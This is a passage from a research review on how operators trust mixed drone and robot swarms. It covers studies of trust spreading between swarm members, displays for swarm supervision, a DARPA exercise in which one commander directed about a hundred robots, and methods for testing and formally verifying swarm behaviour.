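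The study is therefore better evidence against a large pull-down effect than against a moderate one. If trust in the lagging aircraft fell by one point and this lowered trust in the others by half a point, the researchers would probably have missed the smaller drop.

The choice of aircraft for the strike also can't show whether a pilot lost trust in only the lagging aircraft or in all four. A pilot who trusts the lagging aircraft less will choose one of the other three, but would do the same if trust in those three had also fallen by a smaller amount, because the task required choosing one. To detect that smaller drop, the experiment would need to let pilots make the strike themselves or call it off.

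The error in the simulator was also very mild, since the aircraft only fell behind briefly and then caught up. A pilot might reasonably decide that this had little to do with its ability to hit a target, let alone that of the other three. In Shaw's experiment, the unreliable aircraft misidentified three targets in ten, which was a failure at the job that people were judging.

The pilots also learned every time which aircraft had erred, because they either spotted the error or heard about it over the headset. Operators of a real swarm may not have that information, and they can't form component-specific trust without it. In one task with Pang and Liu's simulated swarm, only 11% of the people watching picked out the faulty drone.

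Experience may have helped the pilots keep their judgements separate, as Dolan suggests, but no novices flew the same scenarios, and the participants in Lee and Moray's plant study also kept their trust separate. Pilots may also start with a different level of trust from other drone operators. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, a study of 38 drone operators, found that those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft rated drone systems as less trustworthy.

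The result on aircraft types is even weaker. Lyons said it surprised him, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference between types. The types had different names and suggested different capabilities, but if a SNAKE and a LION could make the strike equally well, a pilot had little reason to treat them differently. There was also very little data on whether an error by a SNAKE lowers trust in the other SNAKE more than in the two LIONs, which is the most useful comparison. If half the scenarios with an error used mixed types, each pilot met that situation only twice.

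In a newer Air Force experiment, the differences between aircraft do affect the pilot's decisions. *Evaluating Pilots’ Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes pilots who each flew two 45-minute missions against air defences while supervising four uncrewed aircraft. In one mission, the aircraft started out identical and diverged as they used up fuel and weapons. In the other, each had a different load from the start. The pilot had to choose which aircraft to send against each missile site, so each aircraft's remaining fuel and missiles directly affected the decision. Myers described the design before giving results. The experiment should help explain how pilots choose among unlike aircraft, which is its main question, but the design as described doesn't include an aircraft that makes errors. It would therefore complement the study by Lyons and colleagues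 without replicating it.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) re-examined system-wide trust in robotic swarms in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. Swarms are a harder case than gauges or aircraft with separate targets because their members depend on one another.

### When distrust ought to spread

Most of this research treats the pull-down effect as a bias, which it was in the experiments with perfect aids. But one drone's error can be evidence about another if the two may share a defect.

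Suppose drones A and B run the same target-recognition software, and drone C runs software that another company developed independently. Each version has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect. With the defect, a drone misreads half its targets, and without it, 5%. Before anyone has seen an error, the chance that any one of the drones will misread its next target is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

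Drone A then misreads a target. The chance that its software has the defect rises from 0.1 to 0.05 / 0.095 = 0.526. B runs the same software, so its chance of misreading the next target rises to

0.526 × 0.5 + 0.474 × 0.05 = 0.287

For C the chance stays at 0.095, because A's error says nothing about C's software.

An operator with perfectly component-specific trust would still expect B to be wrong about one time in ten, when the chance is now nearly three in ten. The operator would therefore over-trust B, even though B has made no mistakes. Under these assumptions, A's chance of a second error is also 0.287, so a well-calibrated operator would lower their trust in A and B by the same amount. The fall in trust in B divided by the fall in trust in A should be 1, while the same ratio for C should be 0 because trust in C should not fall.

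A drone can usually also go wrong by itself. Suppose each drone has a 10% chance of a private fault, such as a scratched lens, that makes it misread half its targets too. A drone with both faults still misreads half. Each drone then starts with a 0.136 chance of an error. After A's error, the chance is 0.366 for A, 0.244 for B and still 0.136 for C. The chance for B rises a little under half as much as the chance for A. If trust in B fell half as much as trust in A, an experimenter would record a pull-down effect, but in this case it would be good calibration.

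If a wrong acceptance is again five times as bad as a wrong rejection, the operator should accept a recommendation only if its chance of error is no more than one in six, or 0.167. In the first version of the example, with no private faults, the operator should therefore keep accepting C's recommendations but stop accepting B's until someone has checked them.

If the operator doesn't know whether B or C shares A's software and thinks each is equally likely to, the chance of an error is 0.191 for each. That is above the limit, so the operator would reject recommendations from both drones and needlessly lose the use of C. If the operator wrongly believed that all three versions were independent, they would keep accepting B's recommendations.

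Distrust of B should fade if B keeps performing well. If B reads four targets correctly after A's error, its chance of misreading the next one falls to about 0.085, slightly lower than before the error. The participants in the gauge experiments had perfect aids beside the faulty one, and some also had information and feedback about the aids. Even if it was sensible to suspect the other aids at first, suspicion should have faded as their correct answers accumulated. The respondents who imagined the oxygen masks dropping had no later record of how the rest of the aircraft performed, so it is harder to say that they were wrong to doubt it.

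The example uses invented rates, and real ones would be difficult to estimate. The result depends a good deal on the 10% prior. If the chance of a defect were 1%, A's error would raise B's chance of an error from about 0.055 to 0.091, and the operator could reasonably continue while someone investigated.

An operator should also sometimes stop using working members without trusting them any less. Lopez and colleagues mention a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work. If one fails, the operator should shut down the others too, however reliable they are. Similarly, an operator may have to recall a swarm that has lost its only relay, even if every scout still works. An observer who saw only the recall might record it as system-wide distrust.

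According to Shaw, a mixed group may encourage component-specific trust, but this may be the more accurate strategy only if the members have different functions. In a swarm, a difference in function isn't quite enough, because if a scout and a strike drone use the same recognition software, a defect in it will affect both.

### Helping operators know what the members share

An operator can't tell from a drone's shape or type name what it has in common with other drones. Which similarities matter also depends on the fault, so the operator may have to group a scout with one set of drones when it misidentifies a vehicle and with another when its battery fails.

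| What scout A does wrong | Which other drones to doubt | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a tractor as a missile launcher | All drones with the same recognition software, including strike drones | Run the same image through another maker's software |
| Reports vehicles 200 metres too far east | All drones that take their position from the same relay | Compare with a drone that uses a different relay |
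| Loses battery power early | Drones with batteries from the same batch | Compare their remaining charge with the forecast |
| Vibrates because a propeller is chipped | None, unless they hit the same obstacle | Inspect the propeller |

A useful label would therefore list software versions, sensor models and the source of the position signal, and someone would have to correct it after each update or repair. Two scouts from the same factory may need different labels if only one has the latest software, while drones from different makers may need the same label if both companies bought the same recognition software. During a mission, the operator would need only the part of the list relevant to the current fault, for example a message that scout A has misread a vehicle and that two other drones run the same software version.

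The experiments give some reasons for caution about labels. In Kluck and colleagues' study, different shapes and colours did not separate people's trust in one member from their trust in the rest, and different names made no detectable difference to the fighter pilots. In the smart home experiment, separate voices did affect reported trust. But if a designer gave separate voices to four drones running the same software, operators might distrust only the first drone that erred, when they ought to doubt all four. Making members more distinct helps calibration only if the distinctions match differences in how they can fail.

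Mator and Piper suggest that if contagion appeared among pilots, it could justify training them about biases in trust. Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to reduce the system-wide effect, and Parnell and colleagues, who interviewed drone operators, recommend training that informs operators' experience. Teaching operators to judge every drone separately would be appropriate when one drone has a chipped propeller, but it could be dangerous after a software update, when the first error may be the only warning that the rest of the fleet has the same defect.

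Operators could instead practise with both kinds of fault. In one exercise a single scout would have a damaged camera, and in the next every scout with the new software would misread the same kind of vehicle. The instructor would tell operators which drones share software, but not which kind of fault to expect, and would show them afterwards which drones were affected. The exercises could also test whether a label works. With the label, operators should lower their trust in drones that share the suspect part and keep it steady for the others, and the instructor should score both. If the instructor scored only whether operators kept trusting the other drones, someone who ignored a fleet-wide defect would get full marks until a second drone made the same mistake.

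## Choosing what the operator sees of the swarm

Saying that scout A shares its software with two other drones helps an operator who can still pick out those two. In a swarm of a hundred, nobody can keep a separate judgement of each drone, so people judge the group by what they can see at a glance: its shape, spacing and speed, and how many drones have dropped out. These cues may have little to do with whether the swarm is doing its task, and the display's designer decides which of them the operator sees.

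Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, simulated teams of ten e-puck robots that had to find a target area and gather in it. They varied the robots' speed, the spacing between them, and how long a robot broadcast its position after finding the target. All three settings affected how long the teams took. Ninety people then watched the teams and rated them on seven-point scales. Speed did not detectably affect how competent a team seemed, but spacing did. In the fitted model, widening the gap between robots from 4 to 36 centimetres raised the competence rating by about 0.6 points.

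The observers also rated how much they would like to have each team as teammates. Their preference rose nearly eight times as much with perceived competence as with an equal rise in actual performance. This comparison probably understates how much performance matters, because a faster team may seem more competent and be preferred for that reason. The observers also gave both ratings within moments of each other, which may have strengthened the link between them. Still, a person choosing between two swarms by eye could easily choose the slower one.

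The swarm's shape seems to matter too. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) found that a swarm's convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the robots, helped to predict people's trust. But *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) reports 20 trials with a robotic cloakroom, where the robots moved either in a grid or more freely, and found that performance and reliability mattered more for trust than the style of motion, although the motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed. Performance was the same in both conditions, so the trials are better evidence that motion had little effect on trust than that performance had a large one. People collecting a coat can also see whether they got the right one, whereas an operator watching a search can often judge the swarm only by its motion.

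### When drones visibly drop out

Losses are a more informative cue than spacing, and August Capiola and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have tested how people respond to them. In their first experiment, in 2020, participants watched recordings of a simulated swarm searching for targets after some of its robots had failed. They were more willing to rely on the swarm in a future search when it had lost 5% or 15% of its robots than when it had lost 20% or 50%. But the participants had no control over the swarm, and their pay didn't depend on how it performed.

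*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) varied both of these things. Each of the 23 participants ran six three-minute searches with 256 simulated robots and earned ten cents for every target found. One minute into each search, some robots failed, and from then on the participant could change the swarm's direction once. Hamdan and colleagues expected people who trusted the swarm less to intervene sooner.

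| Robots lost | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Intention to rely (1–5) | Seconds before stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

The averages moved in the expected direction, but none of the three measures changed significantly with the share of robots lost. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small. They calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the ones they observed, so it doesn't overturn the first result.

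More troubling, participants' ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how long they waited before stepping in. The ratings may not predict behaviour, or the delay may be a poor measure of reliance, because a participant may wait out of trust, out of indecision, or because the swarm is already heading the right way.

A swarm that has lost half its robots usually finds fewer targets, so people may be responding to the results rather than the losses. The third experiment, an online study by Capiola and colleagues, controlled for the number of targets the swarm found, and people still became less willing to rely on it as losses rose. They also thought that more depleted swarms held together and avoided obstacles less well, found fewer targets and explored less efficiently.

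Together, the three experiments make it fairly likely that visible losses lower people's stated willingness to rely on a swarm, even when its performance doesn't drop. Capiola and colleagues connect this with the pull-down effect and worry that people will abandon swarms that still work. But some of the lost trust may be justified. Suppose a search needs five interchangeable drones, each with a 95% chance of lasting to the end. A swarm of ten is almost certain to have at least five left when the search is over. If it loses five and finishes today's search just as well, its chance of finishing the next one is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Controlling for past performance doesn't remove this difference, because the spare drones didn't affect past performance.

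The experiments also expressed losses as a percentage of the swarm, which is a poor guide to how much a loss matters in a mixed swarm. In the eleven-drone swarm, losing two scouts or both relays is an 18% loss, but only losing the relays is likely to end the mission.

### Trust from a good record and trust from an explanation

An operator could learn to trust a swarm because its advice usually turns out well, or because the display shows what the advice is based on. Which kind of trust the operator has seems to affect whether they catch a mistake.

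In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that searched for objects and recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right. The swarm's reliability affected how often people followed its recommendations, partly by affecting how much they trusted it, so knowing a person's trust helped predict how often they would follow the recommendations. With a more reliable swarm, people accepted more of the right recommendations but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Reliability had no significant effect on how long they took to respond.

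In a companion experiment, also with 32 people, the researchers varied transparency as well as reliability. Trust based on the swarm's reliability and trust based on its transparency were both associated with more reliance and faster responses. But people whose trust came from reliability rejected fewer of the swarm's wrong recommendations, while people whose trust came from transparency rejected more. The researchers conclude that a highly reliable swarm needs a transparent display to keep a person involved in the decision.

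The fall in correct rejections can be a sensible response to a more reliable swarm as well as a sign of complacency. Suppose the operator looks at an image with each recommendation and finds it doubtful for 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. If the swarm makes 100 recommendations and 70 are right, the doubtful ones include 18 wrong and 7 right, so rejecting them is worthwhile. If 95 are right, the doubtful ones include, on average, 3 wrong and 9.5 right. An operator who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should now accept everything, and their rate of correct rejections drops from 60% to zero. If a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as a wrong rejection, as in the earlier examples, the operator should keep rejecting the doubtful ones.

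If the display also showed which sensor made the detection and how confident it was, the operator might doubt 90% of the wrong recommendations and only 2% of the right ones. The operator would then doubt 4.5 wrong recommendations and 1.9 right ones, so rejecting them all would be worthwhile even if the penalties for accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one were equal. This may be why trust from transparency was associated with more correct rejections. The experiment found only a correlation, however, and people who read the display carefully may both trust it more and notice more errors.

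### Each drone or the whole group

*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two levels of transparency in swarm displays. The micro level shows the state and intentions of every drone, while the macro level combines them into a summary such as a heatmap of the ground covered.

| Display | What it makes easy | What it costs | What it can hide |
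|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for each drone | Spotting a low battery or a wrong heading | At two seconds a drone, 22 seconds for 11 drones and over three minutes for 100 | Whether the group is making progress |
| A summary of the group | Judging coverage, direction and progress | Little attention, but the operator depends on the software that makes the summary | A single faulty drone, or the loss of a scarce type |

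In earlier work, Abioye and colleagues found that people preferred heatmaps for large swarms, urgent tasks and tracking progress, but views of individual drones for finding faults. A designer can't tell from these preferences alone which display leads to better decisions.

In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared operators' performance with a summary display and with a display of every drone. Each operator helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best of several sites. With the summary display, the operators and their swarms performed better, and operators of different abilities performed more alike. The paper also notes that earlier results conflict. Summary displays did worse when people had to steer a swarm to a place while avoiding something on the way, but did as well or better when people had to recognise the structure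 of a group or when the connection was poor. A summary probably works best when the operator's decision is about the whole group, such as which site to choose. To steer round an obstacle, an operator needs to know where the edges of the swarm are.

Adding detail also doesn't guarantee better results. Abioye and colleagues asked 120 people to direct a small simulated swarm and identify casualties in the low-quality images it sent back. Half of them could also request a better image, which required a free drone to fly to the spot and back. That group reported more trust in the swarm and a higher workload, but didn't correctly identify significantly more casualties. This may be partly because fetching each image took time and occupied a drone that could have been searching.

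*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with ten people who fly search-and-rescue drones in Sweden. They completed two simulated missions, one of which added a summary to the map, a heatmap of where the missing person was most likely to be. The heatmap raised trust and lowered workload. But when Ahlskog and colleagues froze the screen without warning and asked questions about the mission, participants answered only 54% correctly over the two missions. They scored lowest, at 47%, on questions about understanding the current situation, such as the battery level of the drone that had raised an alert. Some questions were about trivial details like the colour of a message, so a low score doesn't prove that the pilots had lost track of the mission.

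In both studies, a display raised trust without making the drones more reliable. The increase may have brought trust closer to the level the swarm's reliability justifies or pushed it further above that level. Neither experiment compared trust with measured reliability, so the increase isn't yet a reason to favour either display.

### What a display for a mixed swarm would add

An average can hide that a whole function is about to fail in a mixed swarm, whereas in a group of identical drones it hides only how much the members vary. If the two relays have 12% of their charge left and the other nine drones have 83%, the swarm's average is 70%, which looks safe even though both relays may soon fail.

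A status by function avoids this. Suppose the eleven drones have lost a scout and a relay. A head count would give nine of eleven working, but a short table gives the operator more to act on:

| Function | Needed for this task | Working | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 scouts | 4 | All four use recognition software version 7 |
| Strike | 2 strike drones | 4 | The same version 7 |
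| Communication | 1 relay | 1 | No spare |

The table grows with the number of functions, not drones, so it has three rows whether the swarm has 11 drones or 110. The last column gives the operator a reason to doubt the strike drones when a scout misreads a truck. The operator could open a row to see the individual drones, so the display would offer both the summary and the detail that people prefer when they look for faults. However, none of the experiments above tested a display like this, and if its records fell out of date, it would lead the operator to distrust the wrong drones.

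OFFSET, the DARPA swarm programme, provides a real case of a fault shared by one type of robot. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a team whose swarm combined ground robots with several models of quadcopter. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots in a model of the town. The display coloured robots by task and kept a running count of available air and ground vehicles. The commander could point at a robot to see its payload, battery level and current task, and whether its data were up to date.

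On a gusty day in November 2021, quadcopters of one older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall almost as soon as the mission started. The team's main hypothesis was that the wind had tilted them past a configured limit, beyond which they stopped correcting. The display wasn't receiving data from the robots, so the commander couldn't try to recall every Solo until someone had restored the link. For most tasks, the software assigned quadcopters by camera direction, regardless of model, so one task could include both Solos and other aircraft. Grouping by task helps a commander follow the search, but to recall one model, the commander also needs a grouping by model.

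### Waiting before giving a new order

A swarm takes time to respond to an order, and in the meantime it can look as if something has gone wrong, because its shape stretches, some drones lag, and drones head in different directions. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before the operator gives it another order.

Suppose an operator orders a swarm flying north (0 degrees) to turn east (90 degrees), and at each step the drones turn through a fifth of the remaining angle. After five steps the swarm is at 60.5 degrees. The operator mistakes the slow turn for a fault and orders 120 degrees to compensate. By the tenth step the swarm is at 100.5 degrees and still turning, so the operator has to give a third order. Without the second order, the swarm would have been at 80.3 degrees and approaching 90.

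A display can help by showing where the swarm is going as well as where it is. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which data delays made a swarm harder to control. When the display also showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, operators with the delay did as well as operators without it. In another experiment, a display that used principles of visual grouping helped people see sooner when the swarm was close to the best time for a new order.

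But waiting is the wrong response if the swarm is stuck. Bjerknes and Winfield's e-pucks took more than two and a half times as long to get clear of a robot that anchored them as they would have taken to leave behind one that didn't. An observer would have had trouble telling the two situations apart for the first five minutes. Displaying the expected settling time would at least let the operator see when waiting was no longer reasonable. In a mixed swarm, that time would have to allow for the slowest type involved, since a fixed-wing relay needs more room to turn round than a quadcopter.

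The OFFSET team had a similar problem at launch. Dozens of robots leaving the same area blocked one another. Most could resolve this by themselves, so the commander normally waited. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the commander intervened earlier than usual, giving orders to clear the blockages. Adams and colleagues attribute the first periods of excessive workload that morning to these orders and to others that sent out more vehicles. There was no comparable launch in which the commander waited, so how much waiting would have reduced the workload is unknown.

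### One commander and a hundred robots

People who doubt that swarms are practical sometimes claim that one person can supervise at most about a dozen drones. Ordinary practice is well below that. According to *GURU* (2026), DARPA reported in 2019 that military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. Julie Adams, the lead researcher on the OFFSET study, told IEEE Spectrum that earlier work, including her own, found that workload rose with the number of ground robots and that performance often suffered. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), from a team in DARPA's underground robot challenge, reports that its single supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew. The team had planned for very little human involvement until the supervisor noticed at the first event that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places.

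How quickly the load grows depends on the job. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to define a swarm size that people can manage in general. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. The rating depended on the previous clip as well as the current one. After a small drop in numbers, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if the effort of the larger swarm lingered. Simply comparing each clip with the last should have made the smaller swarm feel easier. The lingering effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues describe the pattern in the first of their two studies as modest, and watching for a missing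 dot is a small part of commanding a swarm. But the result suggests that a swarm losing drones one or two at a time may not get easier to supervise as it shrinks.

The OFFSET exercise is the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on how many robots one person can supervise. Adams and colleagues studied two commanders at Fort Campbell, who worked alone, with one exception, in shifts of one to three and a half hours. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 reached that level, about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can supervise that many.

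The hundred robots included simulated vehicles. On 16 November one commander had 91 physical vehicles and got 74 of them moving in the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at once. Simulated vehicles are easier to command because they never block one another and always carry out their orders. When the team put its largest physical force of 140 vehicles in the launch area, the two commanders shared the work.

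The workload figure is also less reliable than its precision suggests. The commander's headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. This may make the figure too low, because one commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, at 35% of the total, and it probably grows most as robots are added. But stress also raised the heart rate, which seems to have inflated the estimate of physical effort. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might not do as well.

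An average over a whole shift hides the difficult periods. On 16 November, 16% of the estimates indicated overload while the visitors watched, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds on the following day, when the communication network kept failing as the commander was trying to send orders to simulated vehicles. The researchers asked for the commander's own ratings about every ten minutes, but because of a distraction they missed the one planned for an earlier peak that day, and ratings are probably easiest to miss during such peaks, when they would be most informative.

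One person could do the job mainly because that person made few of the decisions. The team wrote the mission plan beforehand and tested it in simulation. The opening plan on 16 November contained eight orders, each for several vehicles, so the commander began with eight tasks to follow rather than 91 robots. A program called the dispatcher could choose which robots carried out an order. The robots planned their own routes and swapped places when a battery ran low, and quadcopters flew home when they had finished. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety in the field, ran the dispatcher and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another OFFSET system, meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. That system's team also based its large deployments on objectives for the whole mission.

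The exercise therefore shows that a trained person with a good deal of help can direct about a hundred robots through a plan, but not that the same person could check all their reports, because the researchers didn't measure trust or how many errors the commanders caught, only workload, stress and fatigue. The robots mostly looked for easily recognised printed tags, so there were presumably fewer doubtful reports than a real search would produce.

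Trust still visibly affected workload. In a shift that mixed physical and simulated vehicles, the dispatcher was assigning both kinds to the same orders. In the debriefing, the first commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could no longer be trusted to choose the robots. The commander had to pick out simulated quadcopters one by one, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The distrust was justified, but it meant the commander could no longer delegate the choice of robots, which had made a hundred of them manageable.

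## Testing and proving swarm behaviour before use

One person directing a hundred robots can check very few of them in flight, so assessors must gather most of the evidence about their behaviour before the mission. They can use field trials, simulation, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of the system always satisfies a stated property.

### Counting clean trials

If a swarm's real failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that it is very accurate when n is large. After 300 trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure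 rate is below about 1%.

Even a good swarm can miss this standard. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 missions has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure, the assessor needs 473 trials in total to support the same 1% limit on the failure rate.

The trials must also be independent, with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. If all 300 flights take place over one range in ten days of clear weather, they are evidence only of how the swarm behaves in those conditions. If an update arrives after the 150th flight, the record splits into two sets of 150, and each supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

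In a mixed swarm, the composition changes too. A swarm of scouts, strike drones, relays and a batch of scouts on new software had 1,295 possible compositions, so testing each one 300 times would take 388,500 trials. Running these hour-long trials one after another, day and night, would take 44 years. Even then, the 95% confidence would apply to each composition separately. Being 95% confident about all of them at once would take about 1.3 million trials, using the simplest correction for making many claims together.

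### Flying fewer trials

Nobody will fly that many, and there are legitimate ways to cut the number. Each of them replaces flights with an assumption.

| What the assessor tests | Trials | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Every composition | 388,500 | The trials are independent and the failure rate is constant |
| 32 groups of similar compositions | 9,600 | All compositions in a group fail equally often |
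| Each type alone and each pairing of types | 4,200 | No failure needs three types together |
| The worst composition | 300 | The assessor knows which one is worst |
| Compositions drawn at random, as often as they will occur in service | 300 | The forecast of service is right, and an average is good enough |

The assessor arrives at the 32 groups in two steps. They first drop every composition that lacks a relay, a strike drone or a scout, because those groups can't do the mission. They then count each type only as "none", "one" or "several". This assumes that five scouts behave like two, which is doubtful when drones can get in one another's way. For example, Bjerknes and Winfield's model predicts that larger groups of robots take longer to escape a stuck neighbour.

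Testing drone types and pairings relies on the design allowing drones to affect one another only two at a time. In the earlier example, the misplaced relay sent a strike drone to an empty field through its effect on a scout. A trial with only a relay and a strike drone would have missed that error, and a trial with a relay and a scout would have caught it only if someone had checked the scout's reported positions.

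Swarm size is a poor guide to the worst case. Smaller swarms might be expected to fail more often, but the algorithm discussed below keeps a group of two robots together and can lose one robot from a group of three.

Drawing test missions at random needs the fewest assumptions about how the swarm works, but it bounds only the average failure rate. If one swarm composition makes up 0.5% of missions and always fails, there is a 22% chance that 300 random trials never include it. The low average failure rate would not help an operator who ended up with that composition.

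An assessor can also give partial credit for similar tests. If 300 clean trials with four scouts count as 200 trials with five, another 100 clean trials with five scouts would be enough. Statisticians call this starting credit an informative prior. The figure of 200 is a judgement, so the assessor should justify it before the flights begin.

### What simulation adds

A computer can simulate the missing trials. If each simulated mission takes one minute, 100 processors can finish all 388,500 in under three days. But the rule of three then bounds only the simulated swarm's failure rate, which may differ from the real one. For example, if the simulator ignores hills that block the radio in the real valley, every simulated mission could succeed while 5% of real missions fail.

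Flying 59 real missions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure caused by the hills. Exposing a hidden failure rate of 1% would again take about 300 flights, so an assessor who only counts failures gains little from simulating first. It is better to compare the simulator's predictions with quantities that every flight produces, such as signal strength, spacing and the time the swarm takes to respond to an order. This can reveal errors in the simulator within the first five flights, even if all five missions succeed.

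Simulations can differ from reality in basic ways. In DARPA's OFFSET exercise, real vehicles blocked one another at launch, but simulated ones never did. Butler and colleagues want funders to pay for "digital twins", simulations that exchange live data with real drones, and for test sites where engineers can deliberately cause realistic failures. They expect the test sites to take two to three years and the more advanced twins four to six. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) proposes a corroborative approach, in which assessors check evidence from one method against evidence from others.

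### Model checking a swarm that must stay connected

A simulation run follows one path through everything a swarm might do. A model checker is a program that takes a simplified model of the swarm, with a finite number of states, and tests whether a stated property holds on every path from every permitted initial state. If the property fails, the program prints a path that breaks it, called a counterexample.

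In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) applied this method to the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks which others are in range. If it has fewer than α neighbours, it turns round and tries to rejoin the others. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't bunch too closely together.

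In the model, robots move on a small square grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot that moves off the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces one of four directions, is in either normal or rejoining mode, and can hear robots in the eight squares around it. Dixon and colleagues set α to 1. The property they checked was that every robot is connected infinitely often, meaning that it may lose contact but always regains it.

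On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, one robot has 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 states, and three have 8 million, or 134 million on a grid of 8 by 8. Eleven robots would have about 2 × 10²⁵ states even on the smallest grid. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and it limited Dixon and colleagues to two or three robots.

The result depended on how the model treated time:

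| How the robots move | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | Property holds | Property fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| One at a time, in a varying order | Fails | Fails |
| At any speed, as long as none stops for ever | Fails | Fails |

In the three-robot failure in the first row, two robots drive north together while the third, beside them, drives south. After one step the third has lost contact, so it turns north. It is now two squares behind the others and travels at the same speed, but its radio reaches only one square. The other two don't wait, because each still has a neighbour. Extending the radio range to two squares or raising α to 2 produced other failures.

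Dixon and colleagues reproduced such failures in a separate simulation. They argue that the first row is the most realistic, because the real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per movement. This argument is reasonable for identical robots but would be hard to defend for a fixed-wing relay and a quadcopter.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, made the opposite choice and left out simultaneous movement, because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots can't do. Their version of the algorithm, with explicit collision avoidance, gave different results from the earlier model for the same numbers of robots and grid sizes. So a statement that the alpha algorithm "passes" or "fails" is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

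Their main contribution was to speed up checking by recording every position relative to one reference robot, so the checker no longer treated the same formation in two parts of the grid as two situations. This cut one check from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes and raised the largest grid that could be checked with three robots from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. It did much less to increase the number of robots that could be checked. Continuous movement is even harder to check. In one set of experiments by Schupp and colleagues, the checker verified one and two robots in all nine settings, but three robots in none.

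A swarm can also satisfy the property without doing what the designer wants. Dixon and colleagues note that with α = 1, four robots could split into two pairs and drive apart for ever. The swarm would have broken up, but the property would still hold because every robot would have a neighbour.

### Proofs for any number of robots

Kouvaros (2015) observes in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* that a proof for three robots doesn't automatically cover four, because additional agents can interfere with the others and break a property that held before. Checking every swarm size in turn would never end, so parameterised verification treats the number of agents as an unknown and tries to verify the property for all sizes at once.

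Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, look for a cutoff, a swarm size at which the result of checking a property, whether it holds or fails, is the same for every larger swarm. The checker then needs to examine only swarms up to that size.

Their later method, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), models a few robots in full detail and lumps all the others together, recording only which states contain at least one of them. If the property holds in this simplified model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the simplified model may allow behaviour that no real group could produce. The program then adds robots one at a time, looking for a group that can reproduce all the behaviour in the simplified model.

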